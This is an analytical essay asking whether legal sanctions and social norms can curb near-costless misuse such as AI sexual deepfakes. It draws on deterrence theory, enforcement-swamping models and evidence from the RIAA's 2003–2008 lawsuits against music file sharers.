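# Can norms and sanctions curb AI misuse when misuse costs almost nothing?

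## The claim that cheap digital misuse cannot be restrained

Some harmful uses of computers cost almost nothing. A student with a laptop can copy an album, knock a website offline with a cheap attack, or turn a classmate's holiday photo into a fake nude. Societies usually restrain harmful conduct with sanctions, which are penalties that a court, agency, platform or company imposes for breaking a rule, and with social norms, which are shared expectations that people uphold through guilt, shame and disapproval. Since the 1990s, some lawyers, engineers and activists have argued that sanctions fail to restrain acts this cheap. Music piracy was the first major test of that argument. People now apply it to generative AI, especially to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of a real person that someone makes or alters with AI without that person's consent.

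### Who has made the claim

In Wired magazine in 1994, John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked how we can protect our property if people can reproduce it infinitely and send it round the planet without cost. As evidence of the problem, he wrote that the laws against copying commercial software were clear and stern, but only a thin minority obeyed them, "either by fear or conscience". When he asked audiences at his talks who had no unauthorised software on their hard disks, he never saw more than a tenth of the hands go up.

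Two years later President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that penalised indecent speech online, and Barlow responded the same day from Davos with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that people online had no bodies to coerce, lived under many jurisdictions at once, and could reproduce anything the mind created "infinitely at no cost". He thought the internet's "unwritten codes" already kept better order than any government could impose, so he doubted sanctions but not norms.

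Johnson and Post (1996) made the academic version of this claim in *Law And Borders*. They judged that efforts to control the flow of electronic information across borders were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that hoped to take part in global commerce. Goldsmith wrote the main legal reply, *Against Cyberanarchy*. He called this camp the regulation skeptics and said they advised national governments to defer to users' self-regulation.

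Four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, made the most careful statement of this claim in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies with which people share digital content. They assumed that some users will always get hold of a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if it is possible and interesting to do so, and that fast connections link users. If so, every copy-protection scheme leaks, and one leaked copy can reach everyone who wants it. The researchers foresaw "short-term impediments" to the darknet but did not think anyone would bring it under control.

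Yet much of the same paper describes legal action working. Threatening letters from copyright holders led universities and companies to remove music files from their servers. Napster, the first popular service for swapping songs, kept a central index of its users' files, which lawyers targeted. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and they were not anonymous. Biddle and colleagues observed that if another user can find a sharer's internet address, "then so can a lawyer or government agency". They called legal action the most powerful challenge the darknet faced, and predicted that if it succeeded, copying would move to small groups of friends, where prosecutors could hardly detect it.

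Deepfakes revived the pessimism about restraining digital misuse. "Nothing can stop someone from cutting and pasting my image" onto another body, the actor Scarlett Johansson said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), and she called trying to protect oneself online "basically a lost cause". The legal scholars Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) take a similar view of lawsuits against users. In *Deepfake Liability*, they describe suing individual defendants as "an exercise in futility" because there are too many of them, plaintiffs can rarely identify them, some live abroad, and the teenagers among them have no money to pay damages. They propose holding the companies that build the image generators liable instead. They rely on an earlier article by Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, which made the more conditional claim that civil liability cannot help *if* plaintiffs cannot tie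 a fake to its creator.

Others make the claim about the tools used for misuse. A company that keeps its image model on its own servers can add safeguards or cut off access, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, then run and alter the model on their own computer. In *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, Louk (2026), a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, calls such models "a veritable Pandora's box that, once opened, cannot be closed down". He still wants more enforcement, led by governments rather than individual victims.

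### What exactly is impossible?

These writers make different claims, and it is easy to confuse a modest one with a sweeping one. Johansson's first remark, that nothing can stop *someone*, is almost certainly true, but it does not imply her second, that protection is a lost cause. The claim has three versions, which need separate names because different evidence would refute each.

One version of the claim is that sanctions do not change behaviour at all. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues come close to saying this, but only about lawsuits against individual users. To refute it, one would have to show that misuse fell after a sanction was introduced, but did not fall over the same period among similar people whom the sanction did not reach. A drop in misuse alone is weak evidence, because people also leave a service when a better one comes along. One solid case would refute the general claim,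 but showing that sanctions reduce deepfake misuse would take evidence about deepfakes specifically.

**Brief effect.** The claim here is that sanctions cut misuse only for a while, until offenders adapt or the fear wears off. The Microsoft researchers mostly meant this, and Barlow allowed for it too when he wrote that the guard posts governments were putting up at the frontiers of cyberspace "may keep out the contagion for a small time". A reduction that outlasts the news coverage would be evidence against the claim, provided the count covers every channel. Otherwise displacement, the move to another tool when enforcers police the first one, can be mistaken for success. The claim gains real support only if misuse rises again while enforcement continues. A rise after enforcement stops shows that enforcement needs upkeep, much as speed limits need patrols.

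One version of the claim is that sanctions can reduce misuse but cannot end it. Only the complete disappearance of misuse would refute this, and nobody should expect that. The same is true of laws against burglary, so this is usually a weak reason to give up on sanctions. It is a stronger reason when a single remaining act undoes everything a law prevented. If one person strips the copy protection from a file, for example, everyone else can download the result, and the same problem arises when a model's parameters are released. Fakes of schoolchildren are different because each one has its own victim. If half as many pupils make them, roughly half as many pupils suffer.

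### The cost of one more act

All three versions rest on a premise about cost that is less precise than it sounds. The relevant quantity is the marginal cost of misuse, meaning the money, time and skill a person needs for one more act of misuse. It excludes punishment because the question is whether adding punishment would curb misuse.

File copying is one example. Biddle and colleagues recount that before the mid-1990s, friends passed tapes and floppy disks by hand or by post, and a copy could take days or weeks to arrive. The internet, search engines and cheap storage removed nearly all of that delay. In 2002, sharing files still had a small drawback. Most people connected through slow telephone modems, so letting strangers take files from your machine used up bandwidth you wanted yourself, and a great many Gnutella users downloaded without sharing anything.

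Image generation has followed the same path faster. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a 2019 account that making a deepfake took above-average computer skills, including torrenting and path configuration. Now it takes only a computer with an internet connection. In a New Jersey case that Louk describes, a teenager fed a classmate's clothed Instagram photos to a nudification app, a service that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Of twenty such apps in a survey he cites, however, seven put a watermark on their pictures and sold its removal with their most expensive subscription. Safeguards, where they exist, add a little time. According to 2024 figures that Louk quotes, about 20 per cent of attempts to bypass AI systems' safety rules succeeded, and the average attempt took 42 seconds.

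Building the tool has a separate, fixed cost. Somebody had to write Napster's software and run its index, and somebody had to train Stable Diffusion, the image model whose 2022 release Louk blames for much of the nudification trade. Training a model costs far more than running it, but the builder pays for training once, and the user who makes the ten-thousandth image pays none of it. The fixed cost falls on a few builders, often companies with an address, while the cost of running the tool is spread across many users. A penalty on builders may prevent the next tool, but it doesn't change the cost of making another picture with a model already on somebody's laptop.

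### Price is one restraint of four

Lessig (1999), then a law professor at Harvard, listed four restraints on conduct in *The Law of the Horse*: law, social norms, markets (which work through price) and what he called architecture, the physical or technical design of a place, which on the internet is code. The claim that nothing can restrain misuse that costs nothing treats price as the main restraint. One of Lessig's examples is pornography. In a town, a child has trouble buying it because the law forbids the sale, adults would disapprove, magazines cost money, and the shopkeeper can see that the customer is a child. Online, the website's operator cannot see the child, so laws and norms that depend on age are harder to apply.

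A near-zero price therefore removes one restraint and leaves three. Governments can also use law to strengthen the others. Lessig notes that a state can try to cut smoking by banning it, taxing cigarettes, paying for advertisements that make smoking look bad, or ordering manufacturers to remove the nicotine. The tax restores price as a restraint. Lessig thought people who called cyberspace unregulable wrongly assumed either that its design was fixed or that governments could not change it. At the time, two companies made 90 per cent of web browsers, and a short statute could have required both to add a children's mode.

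Lessig conceded that particular designs might escape regulation. An open-weight model looks like one of them, because users can rewrite the part of the design that makes it refuse. When misuse also costs almost nothing, neither price nor design restrains it, which leaves law and social norms. Price and design act at the moment of misuse, whereas law and other people's disapproval punish it afterwards, so both depend on somebody noticing. The exception is a norm that a person has internalized, because they can feel guilty even if nobody else finds out.

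### Why file sharing is the best test available

File sharing has produced better measurements than any other kind of cheap misuse, mainly because people could observe it. As Klumpp (2013) explains in *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*, an investigator needed only to run an ordinary file-sharing program and scan the computers it found. Each offered its files to strangers and showed its internet address. Downloading left no such public trace, which is one reason the record companies sued people who shared. File sharing made up about 40 per cent of all internet traffic in 2010. Sales of recorded music provided a second measure. Enforcement also came in distinct waves, from the Napster case in 2000 to the closure of the file-hosting site Megaupload in 2012, and countries changed their laws at different dates, so researchers could compare places that tightened the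 rules with places that did not.

File sharing was also a hard test for sanctions. Klumpp points out that copyright holders could sue so few of a network's millions of users that the risk to any one of them was negligible.

Nothing comparable exists for AI misuse. A person who runs a model at home leaves no list for a stranger to scan, and those who post the results tend to use throwaway accounts. Researchers rely on rough proxies instead. Louk cites two figures, neither of which counts images: an estimate of 24 million people visiting nudification sites in a month by September 2023, and a 2024 survey in which one in eight people aged 13 to 20 knew a victim of a sexual deepfake.

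Piracy therefore has to serve as the comparison, though it is an imperfect one. Its losses fall on record companies, studios and artists, and one more copy of a song adds very little to them, whereas a sexual deepfake harms a particular person. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, places the central harm in making and circulating the image without consent. On this account, whether viewers believe the image is secondary, and labelling it "fake" does not repair the damage. A sanction that only partly reduced piracy might disappoint a record company, but the same proportional cut in deepfakes would spare a great many people.

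People also judge unauthorized copying and sexual deepfakes differently. Barlow's audiences cheerfully admitted to having copied software, and he argued that when law and social practice diverge this far, "it is not society that adapts". Louk, by contrast, describes near-universal agreement that sexual deepfakes must stop. All fifty American states have passed some law on non-consensual intimate images, and at least forty-five now cover deepfakes specifically. This agreement ought to help, since sanctions would reinforce the norm. But people who make deepfakes anyway may be harder to shame, and perhaps harder to frighten. File sharers were ordinary people doing what their friends did, while somebody who makes sexual fakes of a classmate has already ignored a strong norm or belongs to a group of friends that does not hold it.

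The last difference is that music fans could switch to a legal substitute. Klumpp writes in a footnote that he used Napster as a graduate student, then got a tenure-track job and became a mostly satisfied paying subscriber to several streaming services. The availability of legal services makes it harder to tell how much of any fall in piracy the lawsuits caused. No business can lawfully sell a sexual image of a particular person who has refused, so sanctions against deepfakes have to work without a legal alternative.

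## What deterrence theory predicts when an offence costs almost nothing

Economists model the decision to break a rule much as they model the decision to buy something. The approach comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but have different things to gain and lose.

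For cheap digital misuse, the idea fits on one line. A person offends if

b > c + pS + m

Here b is what the person gets out of the act, c is its marginal cost, p is the probability of punishment, S is the size of the punishment, and m is the burden of guilt and other people's disapproval. The expected sanction is pS. Becker put law-abidingness, income and much else into a single catch-all variable, but m is separate here because norms might work where courts don't.

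When c is close to zero, only pS and m deter anyone. Because the terms on the right are added together, removing c doesn't weaken the other two. A sanction that an offender counts as a $2 loss is still a $2 loss when the act is free. Removing c does change how many people find the act worthwhile, and how many of them would give it up if it became slightly less attractive.

Suppose a million people could each commit an act, and tougher enforcement or stronger disapproval raises pS + m from 1 to 3. The table compares an act that costs 5 with one that costs nothing, under three assumptions about how much people benefit from it.

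| How benefits vary between people | c | Offenders when pS + m = 1 | Offenders when pS + m = 3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 2 (a share e^(−x/2) gain more than x) | 5 | 49,800 | 18,300 | 63% |
| | 0 | 606,500 | 223,100 | 63% |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 (as many people gain 9 as gain 1) | 5 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| | 0 | 900,000 | 700,000 | 22% |
| Long-tailed (a share 1/(1+x)² gain more than x) | 5 | 20,400 | 12,300 | 40% |
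| | 0 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 75% |

If benefits are exponentially distributed, the free act attracts twelve times as many offenders as the expensive one, but the sanction deters 63 per cent of them in both cases. Uniformly distributed benefits support the pessimists, since the sanction deters only 22 per cent of offenders when the act is free, although it stops 200,000 people whether the act is free or expensive. If most people barely care about the act and a few care enormously, the sanction deters a larger share of offenders when the act is free than when it is expensive.

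The claim that sanctions can't restrain free misuse therefore requires that few offenders are close to indifferent about whether to offend. Nobody has measured how many are in the case of deepfakes. A teenager who tries a nudification app out of curiosity is probably close to indifferent, while somebody who sells fakes for a living probably isn't. Percentage reductions in misuse are also misleading where one act does all the damage, as with open-weight models.

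### Safety in numbers

The table holds the probability of punishment fixed. In practice, police and courts can handle a limited number of cases, so each offender's risk falls as the number of offenders grows. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, called this enforcement swamping and illustrated it with a car park.

A thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or take shoppers' spaces and risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, so cheating costs $3 on average and is cheaper than paying to park. But if everyone else parks legally, a lone cheat is certain to get a $30 ticket, so it is better to pay the $10. Kleiman, a public-policy scholar at UCLA, nicknamed these outcomes Boston and Minneapolis. Each sustains itself, even though the fine, the attendant and the drivers are the same.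 The tipping point is 300 cheats, where the average fine equals the $10 parking fee. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) found more generally that multiple outcomes "arise naturally" when authorities must fix their enforcement resources in advance.

The same thing can happen to the million people in the table. Suppose benefits follow the same exponential distribution, c and m are zero, and each punishment imposes a loss of 20 on the offender, ten times the average benefit. The courts can impose 20,000 punishments a year, and people judge their risk by last year's. If 100,000 people offended last year, the risk was one in five and the expected sanction was 4, so about 135,000 people offend this year. With more offenders, each one's risk falls, so 228,000 offend the year after and 416,000 the year after that. The number of offenders settles near 772,000, each with a 2.6 per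 cent chance of punishment.

If there are 60,000 offenders at the start instead, offending falls. The risk of punishment is one in three, so about 36,000 people offend the next year and fewer than 4,000 the year after that. By then the courts can punish every offender, and only the 45 or so people who gain more than 20 carry on. The tipping point is about 78,700 offenders. The courts impose about 45 punishments a year in the good outcome, compared with 20,000 in the bad one, where they achieve little.

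The good outcome also requires that investigators can identify offenders. If they could never identify more than about a quarter of them, however few there were, the good outcome would disappear, and offending would climb to at least 772,000 from any starting point. File sharers were easy to find, so the main limit was how many of them the record companies could sue. For pictures that someone makes at home, the limit may be detection, which extra courtrooms don't improve.

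### Punishing some people reliably

Kleiman's remedy for swamping needs only one attendant, who starts at the front of the car park and tickets every car until the 100 tickets run out. Drivers who park at the front are then certain to be fined, so they start to leave those spaces empty, and the attendant gets further back each day. Raising fines would also work, but only if they reached nearly $100.

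In the example of a million people, the authorities could announce that all 20,000 punishments will go to one region with a quarter of the population. Offending there would fall from 193,000 to 89,000 in the first year, 26,000 in the second and about 120 in the third. The authorities could then keep order there with a few punishments and move on to the next region. This works for any group smaller than about 544,000 people. Meanwhile, everyone outside the region could offend without risk, so total offending would at first rise from 772,000 to about 839,000.

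Kleiman later worked out the mathematics with Beau Kilmer and summarized it on a law blog, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). More enforcement capacity can reduce both the amount of punishment and the number of offences. A temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it tips the system, and concentrating existing capacity can do the same. The abstract of their paper, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), adds the condition that potential offenders must be "sufficiently deterrable".

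Concentrating enforcement takes fewer resources when offenders are warned first. Kleiman pointed out that if 90 per cent of commuters believed a notice about a crackdown, the original attendant could ticket all the rest. But he advised against bluffing, because an agency that doesn't carry out its threats will have to punish more people later to regain its credibility.

The real-world evidence for concentrating enforcement is encouraging but modest. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called in members of youth gangs and told them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang. Many American cities copied it. Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, reports that evaluations of these programmes vary, and that early claims of very large effects in High Point, North Carolina, gave way to "far more modest assessments". The approach also suits gangs unusually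 well because members know who belongs and can restrain one another, whereas the users of an app are mostly strangers.

### More certain or more severe?

The expected sanction is the probability of punishment (p) multiplied by the size of the penalty (S), so a government could increase it by raising the penalty alone, which is cheaper than hiring investigators. In theory, a 1 per cent chance of a $2,000 fine deters as well as a certain fine of $20.

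Becker noted that people with experience in the courts have long believed offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. In his model, this would mean that offenders enjoy risk. If they neither liked nor disliked it, a 10 per cent rise in the chance of conviction would have the same effect as a 10 per cent rise in the punishment.

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives another explanation, which doesn't assume that offenders like risk. Arrest brings disapproval from friends and family and a loss of standing, whatever the sentence. Suppose the fine is 20, the disgrace of arrest is as bad as losing another 40, and the risk of arrest is 5 per cent. The expected loss is 3. Doubling the fine raises it to 4, but doubling the risk raises it to 6. Impatience may matter too. Kleiman argued that many offenders discount the future heavily and undervalue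 small risks of disaster, which weakens the threat of a long sentence. McCrary found in theoretical work that a higher chance of being caught may still deter people with extremely short time horizons.

The evidence mostly supports the courtroom view that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty. Penalties rise sharply once offenders are old enough for adult court, yet a careful study of individual crime histories in Florida found almost no drop in offending at 18. In a national survey, young men who reached adult-court age rated their risk of jail for car theft about 5 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, was associated with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes, but its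 costs probably far exceeded its benefits. By contrast, when police in Minneapolis roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen crime hot spots, total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters, not the severity of the punishment. This doesn't mean penalties can be trivial. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin thinks deterrence rises steeply with the first, mild penalties and then levels off. Laws against sexual deepfakes often introduce a penalty where there was none, so even a light sanction might matter.

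Most of this evidence concerns visible policing, which makes it harder to apply to offences committed on computers. Nagin distinguishes police who act as sentinels, whose presence deters people, from police who catch offenders afterwards, and he finds little evidence that better investigation deters crime. In September 1944, German forces arrested the entire Danish police force. Street robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which visible patrols do much less to prevent, changed less. Making a deepfake at home is like fraud in this respect, because no officer is there to see it. We therefore can't infer from the hot-spots results how much someone making a deepfake would respond to a better-staffed cybercrime unit.

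### What people think the risk is

People can respond only to risks they know about. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) states that tougher sentences do little to deter crime partly because offenders know little about the penalties for specific crimes.

Surveys generally find that people who think punishment is more likely report less offending. But Nagin (1998) explains in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century* that the causation could run the other way. Newcomers may overestimate the risk, then lower their estimate after offending a few times without trouble. To get round this problem, Nagin and others described a crime in detail and asked people how risky it seemed and whether they would commit it. For offences from tax evasion to sexual assault, people who saw more risk said they were less willing to offend, though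 they might not act as they said.

Much less is known about whether governments can change these beliefs. Tax evasion is one of the better examples. People's estimates of the risk rose with the amount evaded and were higher for false deductions than for hidden cash income, which matches what tax inspectors can see. Changing the circumstances of drunk driving or date rape made little difference to the perceived risk. When an offence takes little effort or money, people have many chances to test their beliefs. Somebody who has copied two hundred films without hearing from anyone has good evidence that the risk is low.

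In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) judges that perceived risk does deter people, but only weakly. He cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. That figure describes differences between people and doesn't measure how many more would use drugs if the risk disappeared. He also cites another researcher's suggestion that risks below about 30 per cent have little or no effect. If that's right, the model's 2.6 per cent risk in the swamped outcome would deter almost nobody, unless people greatly overestimated it.

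### Why crackdowns wear off

In theory, a short crackdown can reduce offending permanently. In the million-person example, quadrupling the courts' capacity to 80,000 punishments a year cuts the number of offenders from 772,000 to below 500 in three years, and the number stays low after capacity returns to normal. If the crackdown ends after two years, when about 105,000 people are still offending, the number climbs back to 772,000.

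Actual crackdowns usually do worse. Nagin summarizes reviews by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross of campaigns against drunk driving, drug markets and disorder. The reviews found that most crackdowns had an initial effect, but that it typically began to fade while the crackdown was still running. In some cases, part of the effect outlasted the crackdown, which Sherman called residual deterrence. The fading during enforcement supports the pessimists' claim that sanctions work only briefly.

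Sherman suggested two explanations for why a crackdown deters people at first and then loses its force. People may overestimate the new risk of being caught until they learn the truth by trial and error, or they may dislike not knowing the risk. Experiments show that people prefer a known 50 per cent chance of winning $10 to a gamble whose odds are drawn at random, even when the overall chance is the same. A crackdown could therefore deter people by making the odds of being caught unclear, and its effect could fade once the odds became clear again.

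The two explanations lead to different policies. Sherman recommended constantly changing tactics and targets, which should keep working if uncertainty itself puts people off. Nagin replied that if people are instead overestimating the risk, they are less likely to be fooled repeatedly. A guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives another reason the effect of a crackdown fades, which is that police become less rigorous as it goes on. The guide reports support among researchers for short, intense crackdowns that rotate between places. It also notes that displacement happens but seldom moves the whole problem elsewhere.

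### Making the act cost more

A government can also try to restore the cost that technology removed. Neal Katyal, a law professor, argued for this in *Criminal law in cyberspace* in 2001, shortly after the ILoveYou worm and a wave of denial-of-service attacks had caused billions of dollars in damage. A bank robber needs lookouts, weapons and inside knowledge, and must share the proceeds with perhaps five other people, whereas a computer thief can work alone. Katyal argued that the law should steer crime towards methods that cost the criminal more, which he called "cost deterrence". One way is to impose duties on internet providers and other intermediaries, because they can make misuse harder in ways that governments can't.

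In the model, this is attractive because a cost, unlike the risk of punishment, doesn't shrink as the number of offenders grows, and because it makes punishment more effective. In the swamping example, any cost above about 1.2 per act, three-fifths of the average benefit, eliminates the 772,000 outcome. Some people drop out, so the same 20,000 punishments fall on fewer offenders, and the higher risk deters more of them. Guilt or disapproval equivalent to that cost would have the same effect.

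Katyal noted that many of the tools criminals use also have good uses, and that restricting encryption, for example, would expose ordinary people's messages. He preferred heavier sentences for people who use such tools to commit crimes. That spares legitimate users, but it relies on severity, which Nagin's review found to be the weaker deterrent. He also warned that a provider earns very little from any one customer, so if it is liable for what customers do, it will drop anyone who looks risky. It answers to no voters and faces no constitutional limits. He added that precautions can cut off useful connections between strangers, and that making crime more expensive on one service may only move it to a cheaper one.

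### Obeying without fear

The remaining term is m. Tyler has argued for decades that people obey mainly because they consider an authority legitimate, meaning entitled to make rules, and that this depends largely on whether it acts fairly. People want a chance to state their case, neutral decisions with reasons, and respectful treatment. Someone who feels a duty to obey doesn't need watching, so legitimacy should work even where detection fails. Tyler reports that, when the two motives are compared, legitimacy influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. Tyler (2015) is a little more cautious, saying that legitimacy motivates compliance "as well as or better than" fear of punishment.

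Critics accept the correlation but question whether it is causal. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep find no good evidence that a policy of fairer treatment changes how people see the authorities and thereby makes them more law-abiding. The correlation may instead arise because people who already obey the law think better of the police. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher finds that three decades of research show an association between fairness and legitimacy but provide "little evidence for the stronger causal claim" behind reform. Fair treatment also helps less where people reject the rule itself. Many people who copied music or software saw nothing wrong with it, and a polite, well-reasoned letter from a record company may not have changed their minds.

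Sanctions can also weaken norms. Tyler cites *A Fine Is a Price*, a study of Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. In the model's terms, the fine raised pS but lowered m by more. This seems more likely to happen with a small charge for downloading a film than with a criminal conviction for a sexual deepfake, which expresses disapproval as well as punishing the offender.

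Nagin argued in 1998, however, that formal punishment deters largely because people fear the stigma, and that the stigma depends on punishment being rare. If prosecutors convicted so many teenagers of making deepfakes that every school had several convicted students, the prospect of a conviction might frighten other teenagers less.

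## The US record industry's lawsuits against file sharers, 2003–2008

American record companies began by suing the businesses behind file sharing. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), took Napster to court in December 1999, and Napster shut down its network in July 2001. Users moved to decentralized networks such as Kazaa. The RIAA had so far left individual users alone. Bachmann (2007), in *Lesson Spurned?*, explains that it feared a public-relations disaster and had described music fans as victims of the new technology.

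In 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) started suing people who shared music files. Bachmann thinks the RIAA mainly wanted publicity, hoping that news of a few hundred lawsuits might frighten millions of people into stopping. Such a change in behaviour, caused by news of a crackdown rather than by the punishment itself, is called an announcement effect.

### From subpoenas to mass lawsuits

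The RIAA's investigators could easily collect sharers' internet addresses, but they needed the user's internet provider to match an address to a name. A 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, seemed to let copyright owners demand names from providers by subpoena, without filing a lawsuit or persuading a judge. Verizon, one of the providers, resisted but lost the early court rulings. The RIAA issued more than 1,500 subpoenas in August and September 2003, and on 8 September it announced lawsuits against 261 people.

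Alongside the lawsuits, the RIAA offered an amnesty called Clean Slate. It promised not to sue anyone who came forward, deleted their downloads and signed a pledge to stop. But the RIAA didn't own the copyrights, so the record companies could still sue, and the offer excluded people already under investigation, who had no way of knowing it. Only 1,108 people signed before the RIAA withdrew the offer in April 2004. These details come from *RIAA v. The People* (2008), a review of the campaign by one of its main critics, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had supported Verizon in court.

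The first defendants included a twelve-year-old girl in New York public housing, who apologised publicly and paid $2,000. The RIAA also accused a Massachusetts grandmother of downloading hard-core rap with a Windows program, although she used a Mac. It dropped her case, and a spokesperson said, "When you go fishing with a driftnet, sometimes you catch a dolphin." After criticism in Congress, the RIAA began sending letters before suing. It sent them to 204 people in October 2003. Most settled, for about $3,000 on average, and the RIAA sued the 80 who didn't.

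On 19 December 2003 a federal appeals court sided with Verizon, holding that the 1998 law covered only material on a provider's own computers, not files on a customer's. The RIAA could no longer get names simply by asking, so on 21 January 2004 it announced 532 "John Doe" lawsuits, each against an unknown person at a known internet address. A court could then order the provider to identify the customer, and the RIAA would demand a settlement. The ruling didn't stop the campaign, and by the end of 2005 the RIAA had sued 16,087 people.

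In February 2007 the RIAA began asking universities to forward letters that offered students a settlement of about $3,000 if they paid within 20 days. Students could pay by credit card on a website. Within a year it had sent more than 5,400 letters to 160 schools. The EFF estimates that by September 2008 the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people.

Few of the people sued fought in court. The first case to reach a jury, in October 2007, ended in a $222,000 award against Jammie Thomas, a single mother in Minnesota who had shared 24 songs. The judge threw out the verdict because of a faulty jury instruction and urged Congress to reduce such penalties. Two more juries then awarded $1.92 million and $1.5 million, before an appeals court reinstated the original $222,000 award (Depoorter and Van Hiel, 2015, *Copyright Alert Enforcement*).

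In December 2008 the RIAA announced that it would abandon the mass suits. Depoorter and Van Hiel attribute the change to worry about public opinion. The campaign also had critics within the industry. According to EFF, a Sony executive called the litigation a "money pit", and EMI, one of the four major labels, threatened to cut nearly all its funding for the industry's international trade group.

### A dollar or two a year

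The industry pursued 30,000 people over five years, or 6,000 a year. Pollsters estimated that more than 20 million Americans were still using file-sharing software six months after the first lawsuits, so a user's chance of being pursued in a given year was about 1 in 3,300. With a settlement of $3,000, the expected penalty was about 90 cents a year.

Other reasonable assumptions give similar answers. *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation* (Gain, 2008) reports that Ray Beckerman, a lawyer who defended file sharers, said settlements were often above $5,000, which would make the expected sanction $1.50. The RIAA preferred to count households, and cited 7.8 million that used these networks to download music in March 2007. With 6,000 cases a year among those households, the odds were 1 in 1,300. At $3,000 a case, the expected sanction was $2.30, a little more than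 the price of two songs on iTunes at 99 cents each.

The large jury awards barely change the expected sanction. The $222,000 judgment against Thomas, spread over 30,000 people, adds about $7 to the average penalty and therefore less than a cent to the expected sanction.

The RIAA targeted people who shared files, so sharers faced much more risk than people who only downloaded. If all 6,000 cases a year fell on the most active million sharers, each would face annual odds of about 1 in 170 and an expected sanction of $18. Students probably faced similar odds during the university campaign, which averaged 34 letters per school. Bachmann reports that 29 per cent of students with internet access were sharing files in early 2005, so at a university of 20,000 students, about 1 in 170 sharers would have received a letter.

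To follow Kleiman's advice to concentrate enforcement, the RIAA would have picked perhaps ten universities, warned the students, and sent all 5,400 letters there. Each sharer at a university of that size would then have faced about a 1 in 11 chance of receiving a letter and an expected sanction of about $280. The RIAA instead spread the letters across 160 universities, which made the threat at each one much weaker.

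People's beliefs about the risk matter more than the actual risk. When Depoorter and Van Hiel surveyed college students in 2011 and 2014, about a third put the chance of getting caught below one in a million, and another 43 per cent or so put it below one in 10,000. The mass suits had ended by then, so the students may well have been right. But the 40 or so who had never downloaded illegally gave much the same estimates as those who had, which suggests that something other than fear of getting caught kept them from copying.

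### What heavy sharers did

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 Kazaa users from March 2003 to March 2004. They chose the users from a pool of the 6,000 most active, balancing the sample by musical genre. An automated program took snapshots of the users' sharing without contacting them, so the tracking gave them no reason to behave differently. The researchers compared behaviour before and after four events: the RIAA's announcement on 26 June 2003 that it would sue, the first lawsuits in September, the December ruling that protected users' identities, and the John Doe suits in January 2004.

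Over the four events, most of the heavy sharers reduced the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90 per cent. Most of the lighter sharers also cut back, typically to about a third of their original level. After the June announcement, sharers went online less often but offered more files when they did. After the December ruling, people who were still on Kazaa began to use it more. This rise in use as the risk fell is some of the better evidence that the legal threat itself mattered, although the ruling also came just before the Christmas holidays.

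We can't attribute the whole 90 per cent drop to the lawsuits. The study had no comparison group of similar users whom the RIAA wasn't threatening, and people picked because they are unusually active tend to become less active later, whatever happens to them. Some of these users may also have moved to other networks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not rule this out, though they had some information from a rival network, WinMX. EFF cites a company that monitored the networks for copyright owners and found that newer networks such as eDonkey were growing at Kazaa's expense. Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012), which quotes the study at length, treats it as proof that users simply moved elsewhere, which goes well beyond what the researchers found.

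Users could also remove most of their legal risk by emptying their shared folders, and still download free music.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the supply of music on these networks remained substantial even after the cuts. If 10,000 people offer a hit song and nine in ten withdraw it, 1,000 copies remain, and a downloader needs only one. Obscure recordings are more likely to disappear. If five people offer one, and each has a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing it, there is a 59 per cent chance that no copies remain. The lawsuits may therefore have made the networks less useful to collectors while hardly affecting people who wanted current hits.

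### What people told pollsters

The most quoted evidence that the campaign worked comes from telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project. Between spring and late 2003, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 to 14.5 per cent, and the share who had done so on a typical day fell from 4 to 1 per cent. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* said the lawsuits appeared to have had a "devastating impact". A fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said they did so less often because of the suits.

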